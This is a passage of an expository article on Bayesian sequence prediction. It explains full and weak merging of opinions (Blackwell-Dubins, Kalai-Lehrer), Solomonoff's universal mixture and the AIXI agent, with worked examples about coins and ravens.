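# Weak and Full Merging of Opinions in Universal Mixture Predictors for Acting Agents

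## Sequence prediction, Bayesian mixtures and acting agents

Sequence prediction is the problem of assigning probabilities to the next observation given the observations so far, without assuming that observations are independent. A Bayesian predictor starts with a probability distribution over all possible sequences of observations and conditions it on the observations so far. Since the 1960s, statisticians and game theorists have studied when such a predictor's probabilities come to agree with the true ones, which they call merging. Computer scientists later used predictors of this kind inside agents, which are programs that choose actions to collect reward. This use raises a question that did not arise in the earlier work, which is whether increasingly reliable predictions of the next observation are enough for an agent to predict the consequences of its actions.

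Predicting the next observation well can mean naming the likelier symbol or assigning the right probabilities. Leike (2016), in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning*, compares a coin that shows 1 a third of the time with a predictor that puts the chance at a quarter. If the predictor has to name the likelier symbol, it always names 0, as would somebody who knew the coin. The two make the same errors forever, although their probabilities never agree. This does no harm to somebody who only guesses, but an agent with the wrong probability would turn down a bet on 1 at odds of 2.5 to 1, which makes money on average. Leike concludes that an agent needs merging and not just a low error count, because good decisions require accurate beliefs about the consequences of actions. Merging can be full, which is agreement about the whole infinite future, or weak, which is agreement about the next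 few observations, and the difference matters a great deal for the agent.

### Distributions over infinite sequences

Fix a finite alphabet of possible observations, in most examples just 0 and 1. A history $h$ is a finite string of observations, and $hx$ is the same history with the observation $x$ added. A probability measure $P$ over infinite sequences gives every history a number $P(h)$, the probability that the sequence begins with $h$. The empty history has probability 1, and no probability goes missing as histories grow:

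$$P(h) = \sum_x P(hx).$$

A fair coin, for instance, gives each history of length $t$ the probability $2^{-t}$. The probabilities of all finite histories determine the probability of every event, that is, every measurable set of infinite sequences. This includes events such as "in the long run a third of the symbols are ones", for which no finite history determines whether the event occurs.

To condition on a history is to keep only the sequences that begin with it and to rescale. After $h$, a predictor with beliefs $Q$ gives an event $A$ and a next observation $x$ the probabilities

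$$Q(A \mid h) = \frac{Q(A \cap h)}{Q(h)}, \qquad Q(x \mid h) = \frac{Q(hx)}{Q(h)},$$

where $A \cap h$ stands for the sequences in $A$ that begin with $h$. Take the hypothesis that all ravens are black, which is the set of sequences in which no non-black raven ever turns up. One white raven sends its probability to zero. An event that starts at zero stays there whatever the evidence, which is why so much of the theory concerns what $Q$ rules out in advance. From here on $P$ is the true process and $Q$ the belief.

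### How far apart two distributions are

Total variation distance is the largest gap between the probabilities that two distributions give to any one event. Let $D_n$ be the largest gap over events that concern only the next $n$ observations, and $D_\infty$ the largest gap over all events:

$$D_n(P, Q \mid h) = \sup_A \bigl| P(A \mid h) - Q(A \mid h) \bigr|.$$

Full merging means that $D_\infty$ tends to zero as $P$ generates the history, and weak merging means that $D_n$ tends to zero for each fixed $n$. For the coins with chances 1/3 and 1/4, $D_1$ is only 1/12, but $D_\infty$ is 1, the largest possible value, because the event "a third of the symbols are ones in the long run" has probability one under the first coin and zero under the second. If a quantity always lies between 0 and 1, its expected values under $P$ and $Q$ differ by at most the total variation distance. This bound will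 matter when we introduce rewards.

KL divergence is the expected logarithm of the ratio of true to predicted probability. With natural logarithms its unit is the nat:

$$\mathrm{KL}_n(P, Q \mid h) = \sum_{y} P(y \mid h) \ln \frac{P(y \mid h)}{Q(y \mid h)},$$

where $y$ runs over the possible strings of the next $n$ observations. It is never negative, but it is not symmetric in $P$ and $Q$, and over an infinite future it may be infinite. One toss of the coin with chance 1/3, against the belief 1/4, costs about 0.017 nats. Because the tosses are independent the costs add up, to about 1.7 nats after a hundred tosses.

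Pinsker's inequality turns a bound on KL divergence into a bound on total variation distance:

$$D_n(P, Q \mid h) \le \sqrt{\tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathrm{KL}_n(P, Q \mid h)}.$$

For one toss, the inequality gives an upper bound of 0.093, not far above the true distance of 0.083. For 120 tosses, the right-hand side is greater than 1, so the inequality is uninformative, because total variation distance never exceeds 1.

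The remaining two notions concern which events have positive probability under $Q$. $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ if every event with probability zero under $Q$ also has probability zero under $P$. Checking this on finite histories is not enough. Two coins that produce a one with chances 1/3 and 2/3 both give every finite history positive probability, but the event that the long-run frequency of ones is at most 1/2 has probability one under the first coin and zero under the second.

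Dominance asks for more. $Q$ dominates $P$ if there is a constant $c > 0$ such that

$$Q(h) \ge c\,P(h) \quad \text{for every history } h.$$

If $Q$ is the average of $P$ and some other distribution, it dominates $P$ with $c = 1/2$. Dominance implies absolute continuity, and an example of Leike's shows that the reverse fails. Let $P$ produce a 1 with probability 2/3 at each step until the first 0 appears, and behave like a fair coin from then on. Let $Q$ be a fair coin throughout. On a run of $t$ ones the ratio of $Q$ to $P$ is $(3/4)^t$, which falls below any constant, so $Q$ does not dominate $P$. But under $P$ a 0 arrives sooner or later with probability 1, and after it the ratio never moves again. The only place where the ratio goes to zero is the single sequence of endless ones, and $P$ gives that sequence probability zero. Absolute continuity survives. (Readers of the literature should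 watch the vocabulary here, as some authors say "dominated" when they mean absolutely continuous.)

### Bayesian mixtures

Somebody who does not know the true process but can list the candidates $P_1, P_2, \ldots$ can simply believe a weighted sum of them. Give each candidate a weight $w_i > 0$, with the weights adding up to 1, and set

$$\xi(h) = \sum_i w_i\, P_i(h).$$

A Bayesian mixture is a weighted sum $\xi(h) = \sum_i w_i P_i(h)$ over a finite or infinite list of processes $P_i$. All the terms are nonnegative, so dropping all but one cannot increase the sum, and $\xi(h) \ge w_i P_i(h)$. The mixture therefore dominates each member, with that member's weight as the constant. Game theorists say that a prior with positive weight on the true process contains a grain of truth.

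Conditioning the mixture on a history gives a weighted sum again, with new weights:

$$\xi(x \mid h) = \sum_i w_i(h)\, P_i(x \mid h), \qquad w_i(h) = \frac{w_i\, P_i(h)}{\xi(h)}.$$

When the observation $x$ arrives, each weight gets multiplied by the probability that its candidate had given to $x$, its likelihood, and divided by the probability that the mixture had given to $x$:

$$w_i(hx) = w_i(h)\,\frac{P_i(x \mid h)}{\xi(x \mid h)}.$$

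Suppose a mixture gives equal weights to two coins, one that produces a 1 with probability 1/3 and one that does so with probability 2/3. The mixture first gives 1 a probability of 1/2. After one 1, the weights are 1/3 and 2/3, and the probability of another 1 is 5/9. After a second 1, the weights are 1/5 and 4/5, and the probability of a third is 3/5. If a candidate gives probability zero to something that then happens, its weight becomes zero and stays zero.

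Dominance also limits the mixture's loss relative to each candidate. Sterkenburg (2026), in *Solomonoff Induction*, scores predictors by the negative logarithm of the probability they gave to what happened, added up over time. On every sequence, the mixture's total exceeds that of candidate $i$ by at most $\ln(1/w_i)$. If the true process is $P_i$, taking expectations gives $\mathrm{KL}_n(P_i, \xi) \le \ln(1/w_i)$ for every $n$, counted from the empty history. With two equally weighted coins, the bound is 0.69 nats over the whole future, whereas a predictor fixed at 1/4 keeps losing 0.017 nats per toss.

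All of this presupposes that the true process is on the list, so we want a very long list. The obvious candidate is the class of all computable measures, meaning those whose probabilities a program can calculate. There are only countably many programs, so the mixture exists, but it is not computable. Sterkenburg traces the argument for this to the philosopher Hilary Putnam, and a short version uses dominance. If a program could calculate $\xi$, another program could build a sequence by appending, at each step, a bit to which $\xi$ gives probability at most 1/2. The mixture would then give the first $t$ bits of this sequence a probability of at most $2^{-t}$. But the sequence is computable, so the measure that gives it probability 1 is on the list with some fixed positive weight $w$. By dominance, the mixture must give the first $t$ bits a probability of at least $w$, which is impossible once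 $2^{-t}$ is smaller than $w$.

### Solomonoff's mixture

Ray Solomonoff's 1964 proposal, which Leonid Levin later made rigorous, uses a larger class that does contain its own mixture. The proposal starts from monotone Turing machines, which *(Non-)Equivalence of Universal Priors* (2011) defines as having a one-way input tape, a one-way output tape and a two-way work tape. Such a machine reads bits and writes symbols that it can never erase. A universal machine $U$ can imitate all the others, which in *Principles of Solomonoff Induction and AIXI* (2011) means that for every machine $T$ there is a prefix after which $U$ turns any further input into the output $T$ would have produced from it.

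Now feed $U$ with fair coin flips. Solomonoff's mixture $M(h)$ is the probability that the output begins with $h$:

$$M(h) = \sum_{p} 2^{-|p|},$$

where $|p|$ is the length of $p$ in bits and the sum runs over the minimal programs for $h$. These are the inputs $p$ that make $U$ write $h$, perhaps with more after it, while no shorter beginning of $p$ already does. Without the restriction to minimal programs the sum would count the same coin flips many times over. Short programs contribute most, hence the frequent claim that $M$ formalizes Occam's razor. Sterkenburg doubts that the simplicity bias does much of the work, since the proof that $M$ predicts well uses only dominance.

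Dominance follows from the coin flips. Suppose the prefix for machine $T$ is $k$ bits long. The flips begin with this prefix with probability $2^{-k}$, and after that $U$ behaves like $T$ on random input. So $M(h) \ge 2^{-k} P_T(h)$, where $P_T$ is the output distribution of $T$. *Solomonoff Induction and Singular Integrals* (2026) states this inequality for every monotone machine. In *On Generalized Computable Universal Priors and their Convergence* the constant is $2^{-K}$, where $K$ is the length of the shortest program for the distribution. For a 100-bit prefix the constant is about $10^{-30}$, but it enters the bound on losses through its negative logarithm, which is only about 69 nats. The constant depends on the choice of universal machine, and Sterkenburg points out that for any single string the ratio between the probabilities from two such machines can be anything.

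$M$ is not quite a probability measure. Some programs write a few symbols and then compute for ever without writing another. A program that writes 0110 and falls silent adds to $M(0110)$ but to neither $M(01100)$ nor $M(01101)$. So the probabilities of the extensions add up to less than the probability of the history:

$$M(h) > \sum_x M(hx).$$

A semimeasure is a function that satisfies this condition with $\ge$ in place of $>$ and gives the empty history at most 1. No program can list exactly the machines that keep writing, so excluding the silent programs would bring back the original problem. A program can list all monotone machines if the silent ones are included, and their output distributions are exactly the lower semicomputable semimeasures, which are those that a program can approximate from below with increasing accuracy. $M$ belongs to this class and dominates every member of it.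 For suitable weights, $M$ is also the Bayesian mixture over the class.

It is less clear what the missing probability means. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (2025) takes a semimeasure to describe a random string that may be finite or infinite, so the missing part is the chance that the string stops at $h$. *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence* (2025) recounts another interpretation for agents, in which the missing part is the chance that the agent dies. Sterkenburg regards semimeasures mainly as a formal necessity, and objects that if the universe can end, a universal predictor should be able to encode this in the sequence like everything else. Solomonoff rescaled the probabilities of the next symbol at every step so that they add up to 1. This keeps their ratios, but the resulting measure is harder to compute than $M$ because approximations to it still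 converge, though no longer steadily from below.

### Adding actions

So far the predictor has only watched. Hutter (2003), in *Universal Algorithmic Intelligence*, describes an agent and an environment that take turns. In step $t$ the agent sends an action $a_t$, and the environment answers with a percept $e_t$, which consists of an observation and a reward $r_t$. A history is now a string $a_1 e_1 a_2 e_2 \ldots a_t e_t$. The agent's policy $\pi$ gives the probability $\pi(a \mid h)$ of each action after each history, and the environment $\mu$ gives the probability $\mu(e \mid ha)$ of each percept after each history and action. Neither is a distribution over histories by itself. Together they generate one, by multiplication:

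$$\mu^\pi(a_1 e_1 \ldots a_t e_t) = \prod_{k=1}^{t} \pi(a_k \mid h_{k-1})\,\mu(e_k \mid h_{k-1} a_k),$$

with $h_{k-1}$ the history before step $k$. Everything said above about distances, absolute continuity and dominance applies to $\mu^\pi$ as to any other distribution over sequences.

The product of the environment's factors alone is $\mu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t})$, the probability of the percepts when the actions are inputs. The double bar is there as a warning that this is not ordinary conditioning, because the environment contains no probabilities for actions. A chronological mixture averages environments in this form, so that it predicts percepts only:

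$$\xi(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}) = \sum_\nu w_\nu\, \nu(e_{1:t} \,\|\, a_{1:t}).$$

Suppose a lever pays out with probability 1/3 in one candidate environment and 2/3 in another, the two environments start with equal weights, and the agent's policy pulls the lever with probability 0.9. The history "pull, payout" then has probability 0.3 in the first environment and 0.6 in the second. The common factor 0.9 cancels, so the weights move to 1/3 and 2/3, as they did for the coins. The agent's own actions therefore give no evidence about the environment, although they can in a joint mixture, which predicts actions as well as percepts. Multiplying by the policy's action probabilities also preserves dominance: $\xi^\pi(h) \ge w_\mu\,\mu^\pi(h)$ for every policy $\pi$ and every environment $\mu$ in the class.

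### Value and AIXI

An agent that maximizes reward over an infinite future needs the total to be finite. Leike therefore takes rewards between 0 and 1 and multiplies the reward at step $k$ by a discount $\gamma_k \ge 0$, where the discounts have a finite sum. With geometric discounting at $\gamma_k = 0.9^k$, a reward ten steps away counts for about a third of the same reward now. Let $\Gamma_t$ be the sum of the discounts from step $t$ on. The value of a policy $\pi$ in an environment $\nu$, after a history $h$ with step $t$ about to begin, is the expected discounted reward from there on:

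$$V_\nu^\pi(h) = \frac{1}{\Gamma_t}\,\mathbb{E}_\nu^\pi\Bigl[\,\sum_{k \ge t} \gamma_k r_k \Bigm| h \Bigr].$$

Dividing by $\Gamma_t$ keeps the value between 0 and 1. By the earlier remark about expectations, if neither environment has missing probability, the values of a policy $\pi$ in $\nu$ and in $\mu$ differ by at most $D_\infty(\nu^\pi, \mu^\pi \mid h)$. So an agent whose beliefs about the future are close to the truth in total variation accurately estimates its policy's value.

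In a known environment the best policy follows from a recursion. The optimal value after $h$ is

$$V_\nu^*(h) = \max_a \frac{1}{\Gamma_t} \sum_e \nu(e \mid ha)\,\bigl(\gamma_t r + \Gamma_{t+1} V_\nu^*(hae)\bigr),$$

where $r$ is the reward in the percept $e$, and an optimal agent takes an action that attains the maximum. The agent thus assumes that it will go on choosing well later. If $\nu$ is a semimeasure, its missing probability adds nothing to the sum, so an end of all percepts counts as a future with no reward.

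Hutter's agent AIXI replaces the unknown environment in the recursion with a universal mixture $\xi$. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) describes AIXI as a Bayesian agent with a universal prior over all computable environments. In Leike's version, the mixture includes all lower semicomputable chronological semimeasures, with weights proportional to $2^{-K(\nu)}$, where $K(\nu)$ is the length of the shortest program for $\nu$. One can also build the mixture as Solomonoff built $M$, using a universal machine that reads actions from one tape and random bits from another, and writes percepts. AIXI is not computable, and Hutter offers it as a mathematical definition of the problem of artificial intelligence.

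AIXI is Bayes-optimal, meaning that no other policy has a higher expected reward according to $\xi$. Whether it does well in the true environment $\mu$ depends on how good $\xi$'s predictions are. The recursion takes a maximum over all actions at every step, so AIXI relies on $\xi$'s predictions for the actions it rejects as much as for the action it takes.

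## Full merging: agreement about the whole future

The statisticians David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 that $D_\infty$, which limits an agent's error about the value of its own policy, goes to zero under one main condition. Write $h_t$ for the first $t$ observations. If $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$, then

$$D_\infty(P, Q \mid h_t) \to 0 \quad \text{as } t \to \infty, \text{ with } P\text{-probability } 1.$$

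The last phrase, also written "almost surely", means that the sequences on which the distance does not go to zero have total probability zero under $P$. The observations may depend on each other in any way, the process may change its behaviour over time, and $Q$ need not be a mixture.

The theorem also requires that probabilities conditional on a history exist, since it compares them. With a finite alphabet they always do, because every history that occurs has positive probability and conditioning is division. If the observations are real numbers, a single history usually has probability zero and the division fails. Blackwell and Dubins therefore assumed that a proper conditional distribution of the future exists after each history. QuantEcon's *Merging of Opinions*, an online lecture for economists, guarantees this by taking the observations from a standard Borel space, such as the real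 line or any finite alphabet.

### Why the distance goes to zero

The standard proof follows one number, the likelihood ratio

$$Z_t = \frac{P(h_t)}{Q(h_t)}.$$

It starts at 1. If the next observation has the probabilities that $Q$ gives it, the average next value of the ratio equals its present value:

$$\sum_x Q(x \mid h)\,\frac{P(hx)}{Q(hx)} = \sum_x \frac{P(hx)}{Q(h)} = \frac{P(h)}{Q(h)}.$$

A process with this property is called a martingale, and the usual example is a gambler's money in a fair game. Joseph Doob proved that a martingale that never goes below zero converges to a finite limit with probability 1, so the ratio converges to a finite limit $Z_\infty$ with probability 1 under $Q$. Absolute continuity ensures that $P$ can be recovered from this limit, because $P(A)$ is then the expected value under $Q$ of $Z_\infty$, with $Z_\infty$ set to zero outside $A$. Without absolute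 continuity, this can fail, as it does for the coins with chances 1/3 and 1/4. The ratio converges to zero on sequences from the second coin, so the expected value is zero for every $A$ and doesn't recover the first coin's probabilities.

After the history $h_t$, the density of the true future relative to the predicted one is $Z_\infty / Z_t$. Total variation distance is half the average deviation of this density from 1, so

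$$D_\infty(P, Q \mid h_t) = \frac{\mathbb{E}_Q\bigl[\,|Z_\infty - Z_t| \,\bigm|\, h_t\bigr]}{2 Z_t}.$$

The disagreement about the whole future is thus half the expected remaining change in the ratio under $Q$, divided by the ratio's current value. The denominator has a positive limit with $P$-probability 1, because the probability under $P$ that $Z_\infty = 0$ equals the expected value under $Q$ of $Z_\infty$ on that event, which is zero. The numerator goes to zero if the ratio is bounded, since the ratio converges. If the ratio is unbounded, rare but enormous values might keep the average up. QuantEcon's proof therefore caps the ratio at a number $M$. The part above the cap contributes at most $2\max(Z_\infty - M, 0)$ in the limit, which is zero once $M$ exceeds the ratio's limit on the sequence in question.

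Even when a belief converges to the truth, a single observation can increase its average distance from the truth. QuantEcon gives an example with five possible outcomes, where the belief gives each a probability of 0.2 and the true probabilities are 0, 0.2, 0.2, 0.2 and 0.4. The distance at the start is 0.2. The first observation shows only whether the outcome is one of the first two or one of the last three. The distance rises to 0.5 in the first case and falls to 0.167 in the second, which gives an average of 0.233 when weighted by the true probabilities. The second observation reveals the outcome and reduces the distance to zero.

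Miller and Sanchirico (1996), in *The Role of Absolute Continuity in "Merging of Opinions" and "Rational Learning"*, find this kind of proof elegant but unintuitive, and replace it with a series of bets. Suppose one person knows that a coin shows 1 with probability 1/3 and another is convinced that the probability is 1/4. Let the second pay the first 17 dollars if a 1 comes up, and receive 7 dollars if a 0 does. The first person expects to gain a dollar on each toss, and so does the second. In general, if two people give an event the probabilities $p$ and $q$, the payments

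$$\frac{2 - (p+q)}{p - q} \ \text{ if it happens}, \qquad -\frac{p+q}{p - q} \ \text{ if it does not}$$

have an expected value of $1$ under $p$ and $-1$ under $q$.

If full merging fails, then with positive probability under $P$, there are infinitely many times at which $P$ and $Q$ differ by more than some fixed $\varepsilon$ about a future event. Miller and Sanchirico show that one can always choose events that finitely many observations will decide. Each disagreement allows a bet with stakes of at most $2/\varepsilon$, and the winnings are uncorrelated if nobody opens a new bet before the last one is settled. By the law of large numbers, somebody who believes $P$ is certain that the bets will win an average of a dollar each in the long run on sequences with infinitely many disagreements, and somebody who believes $Q$ is certain that they will lose an average of a dollar each. Some event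 therefore has positive probability under $P$ and probability zero under $Q$, which contradicts absolute continuity.

The argument covers the whole future because its bets may take longer and longer to settle. Kalai and Lehrer's weaker notion of merging requires only that two forecasts agree ever more closely about the next few observations. Such forecasts can still disagree about events further and further in the future.

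### Two coins

Let the true process be a coin that shows 1 with probability 2/3, and let the belief be a mixture with weight 0.01 on this coin and 0.99 on a fair one. The mixture dominates the truth with constant 0.01, so the theorem applies.

Each 1 multiplies the odds in favour of the fair coin by 3/4, and each 0 multiplies them by 3/2. The logarithm of the odds therefore falls, on average, by

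$$\tfrac{2}{3}\ln\tfrac{4}{3} - \tfrac{1}{3}\ln\tfrac{3}{2} \approx 0.057 \text{ nats}$$

per toss. It starts at $\ln 99 \approx 4.6$, so the odds are even after about 81 tosses in expectation. Individual runs vary a lot around this. With 54 ones in 81 tosses, which is the expected number, the odds are almost exactly even. With 50 ones they are still 16 to 1 in favour of the fair coin.

Let $w$ be the weight still on the fair coin after some history, and $F$ the distribution of a fair coin. The predicted future is $(1-w)P + wF$, and its difference from the true one is $w(F - P)$. The two coins are at distance 1 over an infinite future, because their long-run frequencies differ. Hence

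$$D_\infty = w, \qquad D_1 = \frac{w}{6}.$$

At the start, the forecast for the next toss is off by 0.165, but the distance over the whole future is 0.99. After 162 tosses with the expected number of ones, the weights have roughly swapped. The forecast for the next toss is then off by about 0.002, and the distance over the whole future is about 0.01.

The likelihood ratio is $(1-w)/0.01$, so it rises from 1 to 100 on almost all sequences from the true coin. Under the mixture, it rises to 100 with probability 0.01 and falls to 0 with probability 0.99, which gives an average of 1, as it must for a martingale.

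### The converse

Absolute continuity of the truth with respect to the belief is also necessary for full merging, provided the belief gives positive probability to every history that can occur. Kalai and Lehrer (1992) showed this in a paper published in 1994 as *Weak and Strong Merging of Opinions*.

Suppose an event $A$ has positive probability under $P$ but probability zero under $Q$. Conditioning cannot make a zero probability positive, so $Q(A \mid h_t) = 0$ for every $t$. The growing history determines in the limit whether $A$ occurs, so by Lévy's zero-one law $P(A \mid h_t)$ tends to 1 on $P$-almost every sequence in $A$. On these sequences the distance between $P$ and $Q$ conditioned on $h_t$ also tends to 1. Since they have positive probability under $P$, full merging fails.

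The proviso about histories excludes some odd cases. For example, a forecaster might be certain that the first toss of a fair coin will be a 1 and treat the remaining tosses as fair. If the first toss is a 0, the forecaster cannot condition on it and has to make up new probabilities. If these happen to be correct, the forecaster merges fully without absolute continuity. Leike describes a less contrived case, a predictor that always adopts the single candidate with the best balance of fit and simplicity. Hutter proved that this predictor merges fully with every process on a countable list, although the candidate it adopts may assign probability zero to what happens next.

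The converse also implies that no belief satisfying the proviso can merge fully with coins of every bias. For each bias $r$, let $A_r$ be the event that the long-run frequency of ones is $r$. The coin with bias $r$ gives $A_r$ probability 1, so $Q$ would have to give every $A_r$ a positive probability. But these events exclude one another, so for each $n$, fewer than $n$ of them can have a probability above $1/n$. Only countably many can therefore have positive probability, and there are uncountably many biases. Daniil Ryabko proved in 2010 that other methods do no better here than Bayesian mixtures. If some belief merges fully with every process in a class, however large, then so does a mixture over a countable part of the class.

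### More than the theorem needs

A Bayesian mixture provides dominance, which is a stronger condition than the theorem requires. If $Q$ dominates $P$ with constant $c$, the likelihood ratio $Z_t$ never exceeds $1/c$ on any sequence. Absolute continuity requires only that, with $P$-probability 1, the ratio does not grow to infinity.

Leike's example of a coin that favours ones until its first 0 shows that a belief in a fair coin can merge fully with the truth without dominating it. The distance over the whole future stays at 7/36, or about 0.19, as long as the ones continue, because after any number of ones the situation is the same as at the start. At the first 0 the distance drops to zero and remains there. Full merging would still hold if the ratio of true to believed probability were unbounded on countably many single sequences in this way.

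Dominance also limits the expected loss over the whole future. In the two-coin example, the limit is about 4.6 nats. Under absolute continuity alone, the expected loss may be infinite.

### All ravens are black

Full merging offers more than good short-term forecasts, because it can make a predictor almost certain of a generalization about infinitely many observations after it has seen only finitely many. In the standard philosophical example, each observation is a raven, black or not, and $H$ is the event that all of them are black. No finite number of black ravens entails $H$. But if $H$ has probability 1 under $P$, and $Q$ merges fully with $P$, then $Q(H \mid h_t)$ must go to 1, because the two probabilities of $H$ never differ by more than $D_\infty$, which goes to 0.

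Accurate forecasts of the next few ravens do not have this effect. Suppose a naturalist thinks that each raven is black with some unknown probability, independently of the others, and spreads her belief evenly over all values from 0 to 1. After $n$ black ravens, she gives the next one a probability of $(n+1)/(n+2)$ of being black. This goes to 1, and so does her probability that the next ten or the next thousand are all black. However, her probability that the next $m$ are all black is

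$$\frac{n+1}{n+m+1},$$

which for any fixed $n$ goes to zero as $m$ grows. Her probability for $H$ is therefore zero, however many black ravens she has seen, and her distance from the truth over the whole future is 1 from beginning to end.

Setting aside some weight for $H$ at the start would have been enough. If she gives it 1% and spreads the other 99% as before, the odds in favour of $H$ after $n$ black ravens are $(n+1)/99$. They are even after 98 ravens and reach 99 to 1 after 9,800. With the two coins, 81 further tosses were typically enough to get from even odds to 99 to 1. The naturalist's odds grow much more slowly because her alternatives include coins that almost always come up black.

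### How far the guarantee reaches

The theorem guarantees merging on almost all sequences according to $P$. If $P$ really generates the observations, the restriction to almost all sequences matters little. But economists and philosophers often apply the theorem to two people with different priors who watch the same events, and then $P$ is only one person's opinion. Nielsen and Stewart (2018), in *Persistent Disagreement and Polarization in a Bayesian Setting*, therefore read the theorem as saying that the person with prior $P$ *expects* to merge with the other. This expectation may be wrong. They add that events with probability zero are not necessarily impossible, since every infinite sequence of fair coin tosses has probability zero and one of them has to occur.

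One person may also expect merging when the other does not. Suppose a woman is certain of the 2/3 coin, while a man gives it 1% and the fair coin 99%. She is sure that his opinions will merge with hers, but he is 99% sure that the distance between them will grow towards 1, as it will if the coin is fair. His prior is not absolutely continuous with respect to hers, because she rules out the fair coin. Nielsen and Stewart prove that if $Q$ gives positive probability to every finite history that $P$ does, then with $P$-probability 1 the distance goes to either 0 or 1.

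If two people each rule out what the other believes, they may disagree forever. In QuantEcon's example, one person is certain that a coin has bias 0.30 and the other is certain that it has bias 0.75. Their forecasts for the next toss always differ by 0.45, and the distance between their forecasts of the whole future is always 1. Both condition on the same tosses and follow the rules of Bayesian reasoning.

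Even where merging happens, the theorem gives no rate. QuantEcon simulated a sceptic and an optimist who each put a continuous prior on a coin's bias, with means of 1/9 and 8/9. Both priors cover every possible bias, so their opinions must merge. Over 80 sequences whose biases were drawn from the sceptic's prior, the mean distance between their opinions was still 0.49 after 500 tosses and 0.30 after 2,000. Merging was slowest for coins with a bias below 0.004, where the optimist's prior has almost no weight.

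Merging with each other is also different from merging with the truth. When the coin had a fixed bias of 0.65, the distance between the sceptic and the optimist fell from 0.99 to 0.23 in 600 tosses. But the distance of each from the true coin remains 1 forever, because a continuous prior gives zero probability to any exact bias. They approach consensus about the infinite future, and the consensus gives probability zero to the frequency that will actually occur. (Their forecasts for the next toss do converge to 0.65.)

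The theorem's significance therefore depends on how reasonable absolute continuity is. With finitely many possibilities, it requires little more than open-mindedness, since one can give all of them some weight. On infinite sequences it is far more demanding. Miller and Sanchirico point out that the uniform distribution, which looks like the most open-minded prior, gives probability one to sequences in which half of all symbols are ones. More generally, whenever $Q$ gives probability one to a statistic converging to a particular value, $P$ must do the same. Miller and Sanchirico suggest thinking of a prior as a tree with a separate forecast at each node. If two people filled in their trees independently, nothing would make the forecasts agree at distant nodes. In a later paper, *Almost Everybody Disagrees Almost All the Time*, they find that failure to merge is typical in the space of all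 priors, even for forecasts of the next observation. Nielsen and Stewart deny that rationality requires absolute continuity, and ask with respect to which distribution it should hold. No single distribution works for all others, as the earlier example of coins of every bias shows.

The usual defence is to agree on a countable list of hypotheses. If two people give positive weight to every hypothesis on the same list, their beliefs are absolutely continuous with respect to each other, however different their weights. If the true process is also on the list, both people merge with it. Miller and Sanchirico consider a version of this defence for lists of individual sequences. They object that someone still has to choose the list, and that agreeing on so much at the start already accounts for most of the learning. This objection seems right about people in general, but it has less force against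 a list with an independent rationale, such as all processes that a program can compute. The result then depends on whether the true process is computable.

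## Weak merging: agreement about the next few observations

Absolute continuity is a stronger condition than predicting the near future requires. The game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer therefore introduced weak merging, which requires that, with $P$-probability 1, $D_n(P, Q \mid h_t)$ go to zero as $t$ grows, for each fixed $n$. A belief that satisfies this may still be wrong about the long-run frequency forever.

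Kalai and Lehrer had infinitely repeated games and dynamic economies in mind. In a repeated game, each player responds as well as possible to a belief about how the others will play. They had proved that if every player's belief merges fully with the actual course of play, the players approach a Nash equilibrium, where nobody can gain by changing strategy alone. Noguchi (2015), in *Merging with a set of probability measures*, points out that players who discount future payoffs do not need full merging. If each round counts 0.9 times as much as the one before, all the rounds after the hundredth make up less than 0.003% of the total weight. Weak merging turned out to be enough for learning to play an equilibrium, and game theorists have mostly studied it since.

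### From one step to n steps

Weak merging seems to require a separate check for every $n$, but Lehrer and Rann Smorodinsky showed that checking $n = 1$ is enough. To see why, replace the true probabilities of the next $n$ observations with the believed ones, one step at a time. Each replacement changes the probability of an event by at most the average one-step distance at that point, so

$$D_n(P, Q \mid h) \le \sum_{k=0}^{n-1} \mathbb{E}_P\bigl[\, D_1(P, Q \mid h\,y_{1:k}) \bigm| h \,\bigr],$$

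where $y_{1:k}$ stands for the first $k$ observations after $h$. If the one-step distance never exceeds 0.001, the distance over ten steps is at most 0.01.

The sum involves histories that have not happened yet, and the forecast might be bad after some of them. But if the one-step distance goes to zero on almost every true sequence, then for any $\varepsilon$ it eventually stays below $\varepsilon$. By Lévy's zero-one law, the probability under $P$, given the history so far, that the distance will exceed $\varepsilon$ during the next $n$ steps also goes to zero. The bad histories therefore contribute less and less to the average, and the sum goes to zero because it has a fixed number of terms.

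For the infinite future, the sum has infinitely many terms, and small errors can add up. For the naturalist who spreads her belief evenly over all raven frequencies, the one-step error after $n$ black ravens is $1/(n+2)$. It goes to zero, but the sum of these errors is infinite, which is why she never comes to believe that all ravens are black. Suppose a colleague gives a non-black raven a probability of $1/(n+2)^2$ instead. His probability that all future ravens are black is

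$$\prod_{j \ge n} \Bigl(1 - \frac{1}{(j+2)^2}\Bigr) = \frac{n+1}{n+2}.$$

This is exactly the probability that she gives to the next raven alone. He merges fully with the truth, and she merges only weakly.

### How fast the errors must shrink

A theorem by Kabanov, Liptser and Shiryaev turns this comparison into a general test. Huttegger, Walsh and Zaffora Blando (2025), in *Algorithmic Randomness and the Weak Merging of Computable Probability Measures*, state it for sequences of zeros and ones. It uses the squared Hellinger distance between the two forecasts for the next observation,

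$$H^2(h) = \sum_x \Bigl( \sqrt{P(x \mid h)} - \sqrt{Q(x \mid h)} \Bigr)^2.$$

If $P$ and $Q$ both give positive probability to every finite history, then $P$ is absolutely continuous with respect to $Q$ exactly when the sum of $H^2(h_t)$ over all $t$ is finite with $P$-probability 1. Weak merging only requires the individual terms to go to zero.

The same error in a forecast can produce very different values of $H^2$. If the true coin is fair and the forecast is off by a small $\delta$, then $H^2$ is about $\delta^2$. If the truth is certain and the forecast gives the wrong symbol a small probability $\delta$, then $H^2$ is about $\delta$. With a fair coin, errors of $1/t$ at step $t$ are small enough for absolute continuity, because the sum of $1/t^2$ is finite. The same errors are too large when the truth is certain, as with the ravens.

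*The speed of rational learning* (1999) shows that, under absolute continuity, weak merging happens at the rate $1/\sqrt{t}$, except at a set of times whose share goes to zero. Conversely, sufficiently fast weak merging implies absolute continuity, with a critical rate of $1/t$. Between these two rates, whether the belief also merges fully depends on the process.

### Laplace's rule

The naturalist's belief is a special case of Laplace's rule, which mixes coins of every bias $r$ between 0 and 1 with equal density. After $k$ ones in $n$ tosses, in any order, the history has the probability

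$$Q(h) = \int_0^1 r^k (1-r)^{n-k}\, dr = \frac{1}{(n+1)\binom{n}{k}},$$

and the forecast for another one is

$$Q(1 \mid h) = \frac{k+1}{n+2}.$$

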